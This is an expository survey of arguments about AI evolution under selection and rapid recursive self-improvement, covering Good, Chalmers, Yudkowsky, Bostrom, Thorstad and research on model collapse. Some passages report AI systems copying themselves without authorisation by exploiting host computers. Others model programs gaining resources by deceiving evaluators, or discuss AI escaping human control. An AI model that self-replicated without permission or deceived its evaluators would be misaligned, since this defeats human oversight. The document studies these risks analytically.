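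In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment outside human control. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because testers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. A test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in a million uses. A breeder scenario may also turn into an ecosystem scenario if systems use the influence they gain by deceiving people to become able to copy themselves.

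In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thinks the world is further from an ecosystem of AIs than Müller and colleagues suggest. They reply that AI systems have already replicated without being explicitly prompted, and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Besides self-copying, selection would require heritable differences in how well the copies spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Without them, observers could disagree about whether the same self-copying agent belonged to the breeder or the ecosystem scenario.

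### Does foresight end selection?

Boudry and Friederich argue that if an AI escaped human control and planned its own development, selection guided by its foresight would be no more blind than selection by human breeders. They see this as continuing a long trend. People in rich countries have largely escaped the high birth and death rates that drive natural selection. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, so human choices already govern much of mammalian evolution. A more intelligent agent should be able to extend that control.

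This passage is the closest the paper comes to the hypothesis of self-directed evolution. It is persuasive for a single agent, but for several agents it leaves out the selection term of the Price equation. Foresight changes the transmission term, because it affects how successors differ from the systems that design them, yet selection still acts if some planners spread faster than others. Haulage firms in a competitive market all plan ahead, and the generous ones can still go out of business. The historical trend doesn't settle the matter either, because Bostrom treats low human birth rates as a temporary disequilibrium that faster copying could end. To escape selection, foresighted agents would need to coordinate as well as plan, unless there were only one of them.

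Learning might weaken selection without any agreement. In Lo and Zhao's model, a change in the environment leaves one lineage well adapted and another badly adapted. If members of the badly adapted lineage can learn and pass on what they learn, they become more like their rivals, which leaves smaller differences for selection to act on. A lineage that closes 30% of the remaining gap each generation closes about 97% of the original gap in ten generations. Selection alone can be much slower. If a better variant starts as one in a million and its numbers relative to its rivals grow by 20% each generation, it needs about 76 generations to reach half of the population.

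However, the lineages in this model become alike because they all learn the same best behaviour. Agents with different goals might all learn to use computers more efficiently but still differ in how much they spend on growth, and selection could continue to act on that difference.

Lo and Zhao's warning about testing variants against the wrong target is more serious for a lone agent. In a population, natural selection acts on actual results instead of test scores, so it can eventually correct the error as lineages with better behaviour grow faster, though this may be slow. A lone agent would have to discover the error itself, perhaps with the same faulty test that caused it.

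### AIs that design their successors

Harris combines self-directed change with selection in a mathematical model. Biologists often model mutation as a series of small random steps that later mutations can reverse. An AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself, so Harris replaces the random steps with an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which no path leads back to an earlier program. Each program's branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability.

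Humans cannot control which successors a program proposes, but they control its fitness, which in the model is the amount of computing resources they allocate to its descendants. They might base this allocation on how well the program does a set task, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

A program's immediate fitness does not reliably predict its long-run influence, because its descendants may be much more or less fit than it is. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent as the geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness within a program's lineage. This is the long-run average factor by which the lineage grows in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three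 generations, B's is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten it makes up more than 99% of the total. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Over time, branches with lower exponents shrink toward zero as a share of the population. The trait that spreads in the long run is therefore the ability to design successors that in turn design good successors. Being useful now matters only to the extent that it helps a lineage continue.

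Harris shows that fitness can fall to zero under such a process. The proof uses a tree with a single branch, in which each program designs exactly one successor. A successor can have any fitness, so each could be half as fit as the program before it, giving the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Selection cannot stop the decline because there is never a second program to favour. Harris finds the example counter-intuitive, since an AI has no obvious reason to design a less capable successor, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

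The single branch is the part of the model most like a lone agent. In both cases the selection term is zero and the outcome depends entirely on the quality of the redesign. But a lone agent might be able to study its own failures and return to an earlier version, whereas programs in the model follow fixed design habits and never go back.

The mean fitness of the population approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach if two further assumptions hold. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Later redesigns then can't lose a good design once it has appeared, and locked copies of the best designs outgrow all others.

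The proof depends on both assumptions. Suppose each program has only a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, and that successor need not be a locked copy. Harris then proves only that long-run average growth stays above η times the maximum, which is a hundredth of the maximum if η is 1%. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may not keep poor designs rare. Each new record-breaking program can outgrow all the locked copies made before it, and its own failed successors can make up much of the next generation.

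High fitness is good for people only if people allocate resources to the right things. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. A deceptive program is therefore neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under the two assumptions above, both parts rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible reach the maximum fitness of 12. Harris suggests allocating resources based on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling people.

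This result bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection to Darwinian accounts of AI deception. They say that deception would have to grow over many generations without provoking an effective response from designers, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. The model provides a mechanism for the growth but omits the response, because the people in it never adapt to what they see. It therefore shows what happens if evaluators keep rewarding appearances, but not whether they would, which depends on people and institutions.

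Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions and the merging of code from different systems. Because humans allocate the resources, the model describes an advanced form of breeding, not a dominant agent. If one AI took over the allocation, it would become the breeder and could set the fitness of every program. The equations would still apply to the programs it ran.

### What an agent keeps from its past

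An agent that loses its last rival keeps the traits it had while competing. In the worked example, suppose only one system survives, with a trait value of 20. The selection term is zero from then on, but the agent starts at 20, not the earlier mean of 14, and stays there until it changes itself. Whether it wants to may depend on other traits that selection also favoured. An agent that won because it always sought more resources might see little reason to stop.

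Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about alien life. Even if earlier designers had made the aliens, the chain of designers would almost certainly lead back to natural selection. The aliens might keep some of the vices that selection produced unless they had completely left their origins behind. This supports Tyler's guess that a planet-wide agent would have much the same aims as the systems before it. The guess could still be wrong, because an agent able to redesign itself could remove an inherited drive that obstructed another of its goals.

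Training can give traits to an AI that has never competed with anything. In the simulations described in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents cooperated, hoarded resources and attacked each other without instructions on how to behave. The paper attributes this to training data full of human strategic knowledge, which it calls "genetic memory". The environment still affected which tendencies appeared. Attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, even under moderate pressure, but disappeared when every agent survived and only some could reproduce. A dominant agent's behaviour might likewise change once its rivals were gone, even before it redesigned anything.

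Some inherited traits would persist after the conditions that favored them ended. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. If the researchers then stopped charging and kept only one of those agents, its prompt might still tell it to answer without writing out its working, and it would keep getting most of its sums wrong until the agent or someone else rewrote the prompt.

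## How does the argument for rapid self-improvement work?

Premise 2 of the joined argument, that a self-improving AI could improve very fast, comes from a line of thought about machines that design machines and has nothing to do with natural selection. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of a rapid transition to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good first described the mechanism in 1959 and named it an intelligence explosion in 1965.

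Good's ultraintelligent machine would design a better machine, which would then design an even better one. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use. His argument did not specify how fast the machines would improve. Each might be 50% better than its designer or only 0.1% better, and each round of design might take a week or a decade.

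### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

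1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers chose cautious time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

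The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but they cannot adjust the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it in this way. He expects that the first AI will either come from such a method or help people find one.

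Chalmers identified the assumption behind Good's step from AI+ to AI++. This is the "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%. Good's reasoning is equally compatible with both sequences.

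Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not better. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers run on computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole series four years. Either explosion could happen without the other. If they happened together, with each generation twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, all 49 generations would fit into those four years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, though Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are close to them.

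Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restated the argument without that assumption. His version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it, such as scientific reasoning. It is an open question in each case whether they do rise together. AI programmers that write ever better successors might not get any better at diplomacy or war, the abilities an agent would need to hold off its rivals.

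Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to rapid self-improvement. People might prevent AI+, or an AI+ might realise that creating a successor was not in its own interests. This wouldn't refute premise 2 of the joined argument, which says only that an AI could improve very fast. But it suggests a link with the part about selection, since an AI with no rivals could decline to create a successor at little risk.

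### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Chalmers had shown that the argument depends on the size of each gain relative to the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as an investment problem. A system uses mental work to improve its hardware or algorithms, which lets it do more mental work, which it uses to make further improvements. Yudkowsky calls the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

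The report illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its output depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. Below one, output levelled off. On the day of the first self-sustaining reaction, the figure was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how soon gains can be reinvested as well as on the return. An AI could reinvest its gains sooner by rewriting its software or renting more servers than by waiting for a new chip factory.

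Yudkowsky intended the reactor as an illustration and not as evidence, and used it to sort out three positions:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns fall away quickly. If work *w* yields a gain of log(*w*), then 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91 units. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the yield only to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", growth continues much as the world economy has grown, at a rate that rises gradually as AI takes over more of the work. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, and the report followed a long online debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held in 2008.
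- In an "intelligence explosion", one system obtains large returns with short delays and moves far ahead of human experience. This is Yudkowsky's own position.

The historical evidence is mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to search a fixed number of moves further ahead, which suggests that self-improvement would slow down. But better algorithms also made these programs much stronger. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. Human evolution also seems not to have needed exponentially more time for each gain, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is very oversimplified.

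Human brains stayed much the same while people invented agriculture, science and computers, and chess programs did not write their successors, so none of these cases involves a researcher that improves itself. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to model the underlying causes rather than weigh historical trends against each other. If engineers who think at a constant speed can double the speed of chips every 18 months, engineers who run on those chips should need less time. That seems right as long as chip design depends mostly on thinking, but it doesn't show how much less time they would need.

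### Bostrom's takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the question into one about the length of a particular period, the "takeoff". It starts when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. Bostrom distinguishes three lengths:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the time |
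|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use institutions and systems that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations made beforehand |

The speed depends on a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into gains. If ten times as many good researchers work on a system, but each improvement is ten times as hard, the system improves no faster than before. Bostrom says the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

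Optimisation power can come from the system itself, from the project that owns it, or from the rest of the world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work starts to drive most of its improvement. Suppose people contribute 9 units of effort and the system contributes 1. Doubling the system's contribution raises total effort by 10%, from 10 to 11. At crossover the system also contributes 9, and doubling that raises the total by 50%. When it contributes 90, doubling raises the total by 91%, so almost all of each gain goes into producing the next one.

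Few existing projects are anywhere near that point. In *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading group's guides, Grace considers what would happen if Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their working time and finish the next improvement very slightly sooner. Google would approach crossover only if its products provided most of what its employees needed to do their work.

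Bostrom's case for a moderate or fast takeoff has two parts. First, optimisation power will probably rise. A machine that reaches human level will attract money and researchers, and after crossover its own growing ability will add to the effort. Second, recalcitrance may be low at about the same time, for three main reasons.

Unused hardware is one reason self-improvement could be rapid. If software turns out to be the harder problem, cheap computers may be plentiful by the time someone solves it. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe how copies of a human-level AI could then spread across existing machines until they outnumbered people. The cost of expanding an AI depends heavily on the hardware it starts with. Bostrom estimates that a project whose system ran on a personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while a system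 that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more to enlarge.

Civilisation has also produced a huge store of text. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads vastly faster. It could master the Library of Congress within weeks and would then know far more than any human, without any change to its basic design.

The third possibility is that researchers miss one insight for years while every other component keeps improving. The first system to include it might then go from well below human level to well above it in a single step. This could happen in any field, however, and Bostrom gives no strong reason to expect it in AI.

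A commenter on Grace's guide doubted that developers would leave cheap hardware and free text unused until their system reached human level. Modern language models support this doubt about text, because they learn from much of the web long before they can do research. Both sources of improvement are also limited, so they could start a takeoff but not sustain one. Continued improvement would have to come mostly from feedback after crossover.

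Bostrom illustrates the feedback with a numerical example. Suppose that constant human effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way once the system reaches crossover and contributes as much as the people do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system is a thousand times as intelligent 17.9 months after crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity.

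Bostrom offers this as one possible trajectory and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though a slow one remains possible. Grace divides the chapter's reasoning into ten steps and considers the most controversial to be the claim that either growth before crossover will itself be explosive or crossover will be close. Bostrom assumes this step by starting his example at crossover.

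### How the outcome depends on returns

A slightly more general equation shows how much depends on returns. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, as it nearly would well after crossover. Let *I* be its intelligence, starting at 1, and let

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*r*.

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant *k* sets the initial pace, which is 0.5 a year in this example. The exponent *r* describes the returns. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, *r* = 1 means recalcitrance stays constant. Improvements get harder to find as the system gets better if *r* is below 1, and easier if it is above 1.

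| *r* | Recalcitrance as *I* grows | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 4 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises in proportion to *I* | 1.50 | 3 | 198 years |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of *I* | 1.56 | 4 | 36 years |
| 1 | Stays constant | 1.65 | 7.4 | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | Falls with the square root of *I* | 1.78 | Infinite | 3.6 years |

With *r* = 0.5, the solution is *I* = (1 + *t*/4)², which keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes about 1.7 years and the second about 2.3. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 1.4 years. With *r* = 1.5, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)². The first doubling takes about 1.2 years and the second about 0.8. Later doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into four years.

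No real system would become infinitely intelligent in year four. The infinity means that some condition the model relies on must have failed earlier. The machine might have run out of energy, for instance, or approached the physical limits of computation. The equation predicts only that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the equation stopped it. It can't predict when that would happen or how intelligent the machine would be by then.

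The four cases are hard to tell apart at first, because after a year the largest value is less than 20% above the smallest. An observer with a year of somewhat noisy measurements could not say whether the system would reach 100 in less than four years or in nearly two centuries.

The first row is a case that Benthall (2015) used against Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If recalcitrance eventually rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and growth is linear instead of explosive. Benthall says Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence. But Bostrom does discuss diminishing returns, and argues that a takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance rose only moderately.

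The equation supports Bostrom on this point if the initial pace is high enough. With *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 50 a year instead of 0.5, the system would reach 100 in a little over four months, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before. This would not strictly be an intelligence explosion, because the proportional growth rate would be falling, but it might be fast enough for premise 2. A high *r* does not guarantee a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. With *k* = 0.5, even the case that ends in infinity takes 3.6 years to reach 100, which makes it a moderate takeoff. An argument for a takeoff within days therefore needs evidence about *k* as well as *r*.

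### What the equation assumes

Anyone who uses the equation to predict the behaviour of a real AI makes at least four assumptions, all of which have critics.

1. *Intelligence is a single quantity.* Benthall points out that Bostrom supplies no unit for it, and the choice of scale affects the result. A system that scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years is growing exponentially. On a scale that counts doublings, the same system scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Chalmers accepts that some rescaled measure will almost always make the argument fail, and so restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

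2. *Gains feed back into research ability.* A system that becomes better at translation or driving may be no better at designing AI. Even a faster system may not count. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that buying more memory improves almost any program without making it better at improving itself. A program that invented a faster kind of memory would come closer.

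3. *Returns do not fall too fast.* Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% more efficient the second. After a few more rounds it would find nothing left to improve. Each version really does help to produce the next, yet the whole process yields a gain of roughly a quarter.

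4. *Inputs other than thought do not bind.* Suppose a new design takes ten months of thinking and two months of experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the work takes 2.1 months instead of 12, so it is less than six times as fast. However quickly the system thinks, it can't finish in under two months unless it also finds a way to shorten the experiments or do without them.

The third and fourth assumptions partly overlap. A shortage of chips or data would lower *r* in the equation, since extra intelligence would then produce smaller gains. It is still useful to separate them, because a system that is short of chips needs a factory rather than better ideas.

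### One program or a laboratory

Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which one program edits its own code, from indirect forms, in which several AI systems, or AI systems and people together, build the next system. For example, a laboratory could have thousands of AI systems working as researchers. Some propose designs, others run experiments, and together they train a new model that takes over their jobs. The laboratory gets better at AI research with each round, although none of its members changes itself.

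Rewriting itself and building a successor are less different for a program than they seem. After many rewrites, a program may contain almost none of its original code, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" would then refer to. One answer is that the program builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. In both cases, a new system replaces the old one, and the goals may or may not survive.

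Premise 2 does not require direct self-improvement. Good's machine designs other machines, and each system in Chalmers's argument creates the next. Bostrom says that designing a successor counts as self-improvement here, and Yudkowsky also includes an AI that builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent servers. So evidence that programs are bad at rewriting themselves would not refute the premise. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that systems which revise their own answers or prompts tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and that the more successful ones depend on outside tests. A laboratory can supply those tests by running experiments, but the experiments slow it down. Training a new model takes longer than editing a line of code, and building chips takes longer still. A takeoff within hours would probably need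 either direct rewriting or a large amount of unused hardware, while a takeoff over months or years could happen through laboratory work.

The later premises require more of a laboratory than premise 2 does. To leave every rival behind, it would have to keep most of its improvements to itself. It would be an agent that directs its own development only if its many systems acted on shared goals and each new model inherited them. Otherwise, the laboratory would contain a population of variants, and selection could favor whichever kinds the laboratory copied most.

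Premise 2 could be true of an industry without being true of any single agent in it. Suppose three laboratories sell one another tools and publish their best ideas. AI systems might do nearly all the research at each of them, yet most of each laboratory's progress would still come from the other two. The industry would have passed crossover, but a laboratory that cut itself off to get ahead would lose two of the three sources of its improvement.

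## Which assumptions behind rapid self-improvement do critics reject?

Some critics of premise 2, the claim that a self-improving AI could improve very fast, argue that a system can gain little by changing itself. Others accept that AI can improve itself but doubt that it could do so explosively. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in detail against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of AI systems will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Premise 2 is a weaker claim, because an AI that made ten years' worth of progress in one year and then stopped would satisfy it.

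### Rewriting code without new data

Benthall starts from the idea that getting better at anything, including AI design, partly means getting better at predicting what will happen. If an agent can do little to improve its own predictions, it can't set off an intelligence explosion by itself. The argument models prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*).

*H* is a hypothesis about the world and *D* is the data the agent has observed. P(*H*), the prior, is the probability the agent gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(*D*|*H*), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*D*) is how probable the data are across all the hypotheses. The result, P(*H*|*D*), is how probable the agent should now consider the hypothesis.

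Suppose a haulage firm's AI must predict whether a new engine part will fail in 10% or 20% of lorries, and initially considers the two rates equally likely. The part then fails in two of the first ten lorries. Bayes' rule gives the higher rate a probability of 61%. If the AI makes arithmetic errors, it can improve by correcting its code. Once it calculates correctly, further redesign won't change the 61%. To become more certain, it needs data from more lorries. If the part failed in 20 out of 100, the probability would be about 99%.

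Benthall identifies four things an agent could improve, and asks what limits each.

| Factor | What the agent could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Follow Bayes' rule more closely | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Find faster algorithms | The hardware it runs on |
| Prior | Change its starting assumptions | It has no basis for choosing better ones without data |
| Data | Observe more of the world | None, but the cost depends on the world |

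The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but the model doesn't show how close existing systems are to them. Unlike real programs, an ideal Bayesian agent sees every consequence of its data at once. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet programmers have spent decades finding better ways to compute it. Yampolskiy points out that checkers, by contrast, leaves no room for greater intelligence to improve on perfect play, because researchers have solved the game completely.

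The argument is weaker against an agent that can buy hardware and run experiments. More hardware raises the limit on speed, and experiments supply data. Better thinking also makes each experiment more informative. Suppose one of a machine's 1,024 components is faulty, and a test shows whether any chosen group contains the fault. Testing components one by one takes about 512 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining components each time takes ten. But no redesign of the agent could guarantee finding the fault in fewer than ten tests. If the tests run one at a time and each takes a day, the agent must wait ten days.

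Benthall accepts that hardware and data can keep growing, but replies that they may become harder to obtain with each round, which would slow self-improvement. That is possible, but it depends on the agent's surroundings, and Bayes' rule doesn't settle it. Benthall calls the argument "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, but it counts strongly against one scenario, in which a program sealed off from the world rewrites itself for a few hours and ends up with facts that its data never contained.

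### Software that runs out of improvements

Even where data are not the problem, self-improvement may stop on its own. Yampolskiy's program that speeds up other programs soon reaches a fixed point, a version of its own code that it cannot improve further, because each faster version applies the same tricks sooner without adding new ones.

Yampolskiy therefore reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that can replace its whole approach more than once. Such software could search all possible programs up to some length and keep any that is provably better. This would find an improvement if one existed, but there are more than a million trillion trillion programs of just 100 bits, and useful programs are far longer. Alternatively, a system could have enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement. In 2015 Yampolskiy considered it an open question whether any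 system could deliberately invent one more capable than itself, and knew of no working examples.

Partial examples of self-improvement now exist. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, including work on agents that rewrite their own code and on AI systems that discover algorithms developers then use to build AI. Nearly all of this research is what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed standard set from outside. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the methods of improvement. The general claim that software cannot usefully improve itself is therefore no longer tenable, but there is much less evidence about software that keeps changing how it improves.

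### Learning from one's own output

An AI short of data might try to make its own, since a language model can write millions of pages to train its successor. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Shumailov and colleagues that made this look unpromising. Indiscriminate training on model-written content caused model collapse, a set of "irreversible defects" in which rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed.

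Sampling alone can produce the effect. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of the original text mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor then has no information about the disease to pass on, so the loss is permanent unless later models get text from another source. Larger samples make each loss less likely.

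Whether quality falls depends largely on what developers do with the original data. The 2026 review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training includes too little fresh real data. Developers can reduce the damage by adding synthetic text to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that even a small reserve of real data can stabilise learning. In the example, a successor that also read the original text would still learn about the disease.

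Outside checks can turn decline into improvement. Suppose a model gets one mathematical proof in ten right and attempts 1,000. If a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, rejects the invalid attempts, about 100 correct proofs remain, and these are better training material than the model's average output. The checker adds information the model lacked, which is which attempts were right, without observing anything new about the world. A laboratory experiment can also supply new observations. Self-generated data can sometimes help even without a separate checker, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites a range of settings in which models improved by training on their own predictions.

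Most checks are less reliable than a proof checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses imperfect checks mathematically for the simple case of fitting a linear relationship to data. Filtering the data with a human or a better model prevented collapse and brought early gains. But in the long run the model converged on the verifier's own estimate, so the gains would level off or even reverse unless the verifier was perfect. In a test with handwritten digits, a model that started from 500 real images drew clearer digits when a verifier filtered its training data, and badly degraded ones without the filter.

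*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes such filtering as moving collapse elsewhere instead of eliminating it. In the long run, the model's true reward may fall below the verifier's figure by as much as *C*√(2*ε*), where *C* is the largest possible reward and *ε* measures how far the verifier diverges from the truth. If *C* is 1 and *ε* is 0.02, the shortfall could reach 0.2. To halve this maximum, developers would have to cut *ε* to a quarter.

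Chen and colleagues find much the same pattern in their survey. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and degrades where no such check exists. Language models that reconsider their own reasoning without outside feedback can make it worse. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, rounds of revision made the translations more fluent but improved their faithfulness to the original less consistently.

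These results refute the idea that a model can improve in a closed loop, using only itself. Premise 2 can still hold for a system with access to good checks, but the speed of improvement then depends on the speed of checking. A computer can verify many proofs in a day, while a trial of a new crop takes a growing season. A proof checker also can't help decide which theorems are worth proving. Chen and colleagues describe this choice of what to evaluate as a separate obstacle that better verification would not remove.

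### The burden of proof

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt explosive growth. The first is that sustained acceleration is so unusual that claims of it require exceptionally good evidence. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations forecast that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

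A longer view of the same history supports the idea of acceleration more. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rates of population and the economy increased greatly over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people. The trend eventually failed, but a forecaster who ruled out acceleration on principle would have been wrong for most of that time. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for claims of growth across many orders of magnitude, but less so for claims of a few years of unusually fast progress.

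Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't meet the burden. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence, by comparing Turing with an average person. Chalmers says a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns a particular skill rather than intelligence in general.

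The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. Yampolskiy responds in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that Chalmers openly states the proportionality thesis as an assumption. That describes Chalmers fairly, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance either too modest or too speculative. More hardware and more reading would improve an AI, but the Library of Congress is already available to humanity as a whole and hasn't made it superintelligent. Thorstad thinks the suggestion that a single missing insight could complete the system restates the hope it is meant to support. These criticisms seem to show that Bostrom's list doesn't establish an explosion, but they leave open whether one is likely. Ord adds that observations over a limited range can neither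 confirm nor exclude explosive growth, because such growth depends on returns across the whole range. A few years of disappointing progress would therefore be weak evidence against explosive growth.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

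That is probably true, but AI could also increase the number of researchers. Ord explains the effect with a model from growth economics, in which *λ* measures how much useful effort rises with the number of researchers, allowing for duplicated work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each gain in efficiency lets more AI researchers run at once. The returns exponent *r* in the growth equation is then 1 + *λ* − *β*, and growth accelerates whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

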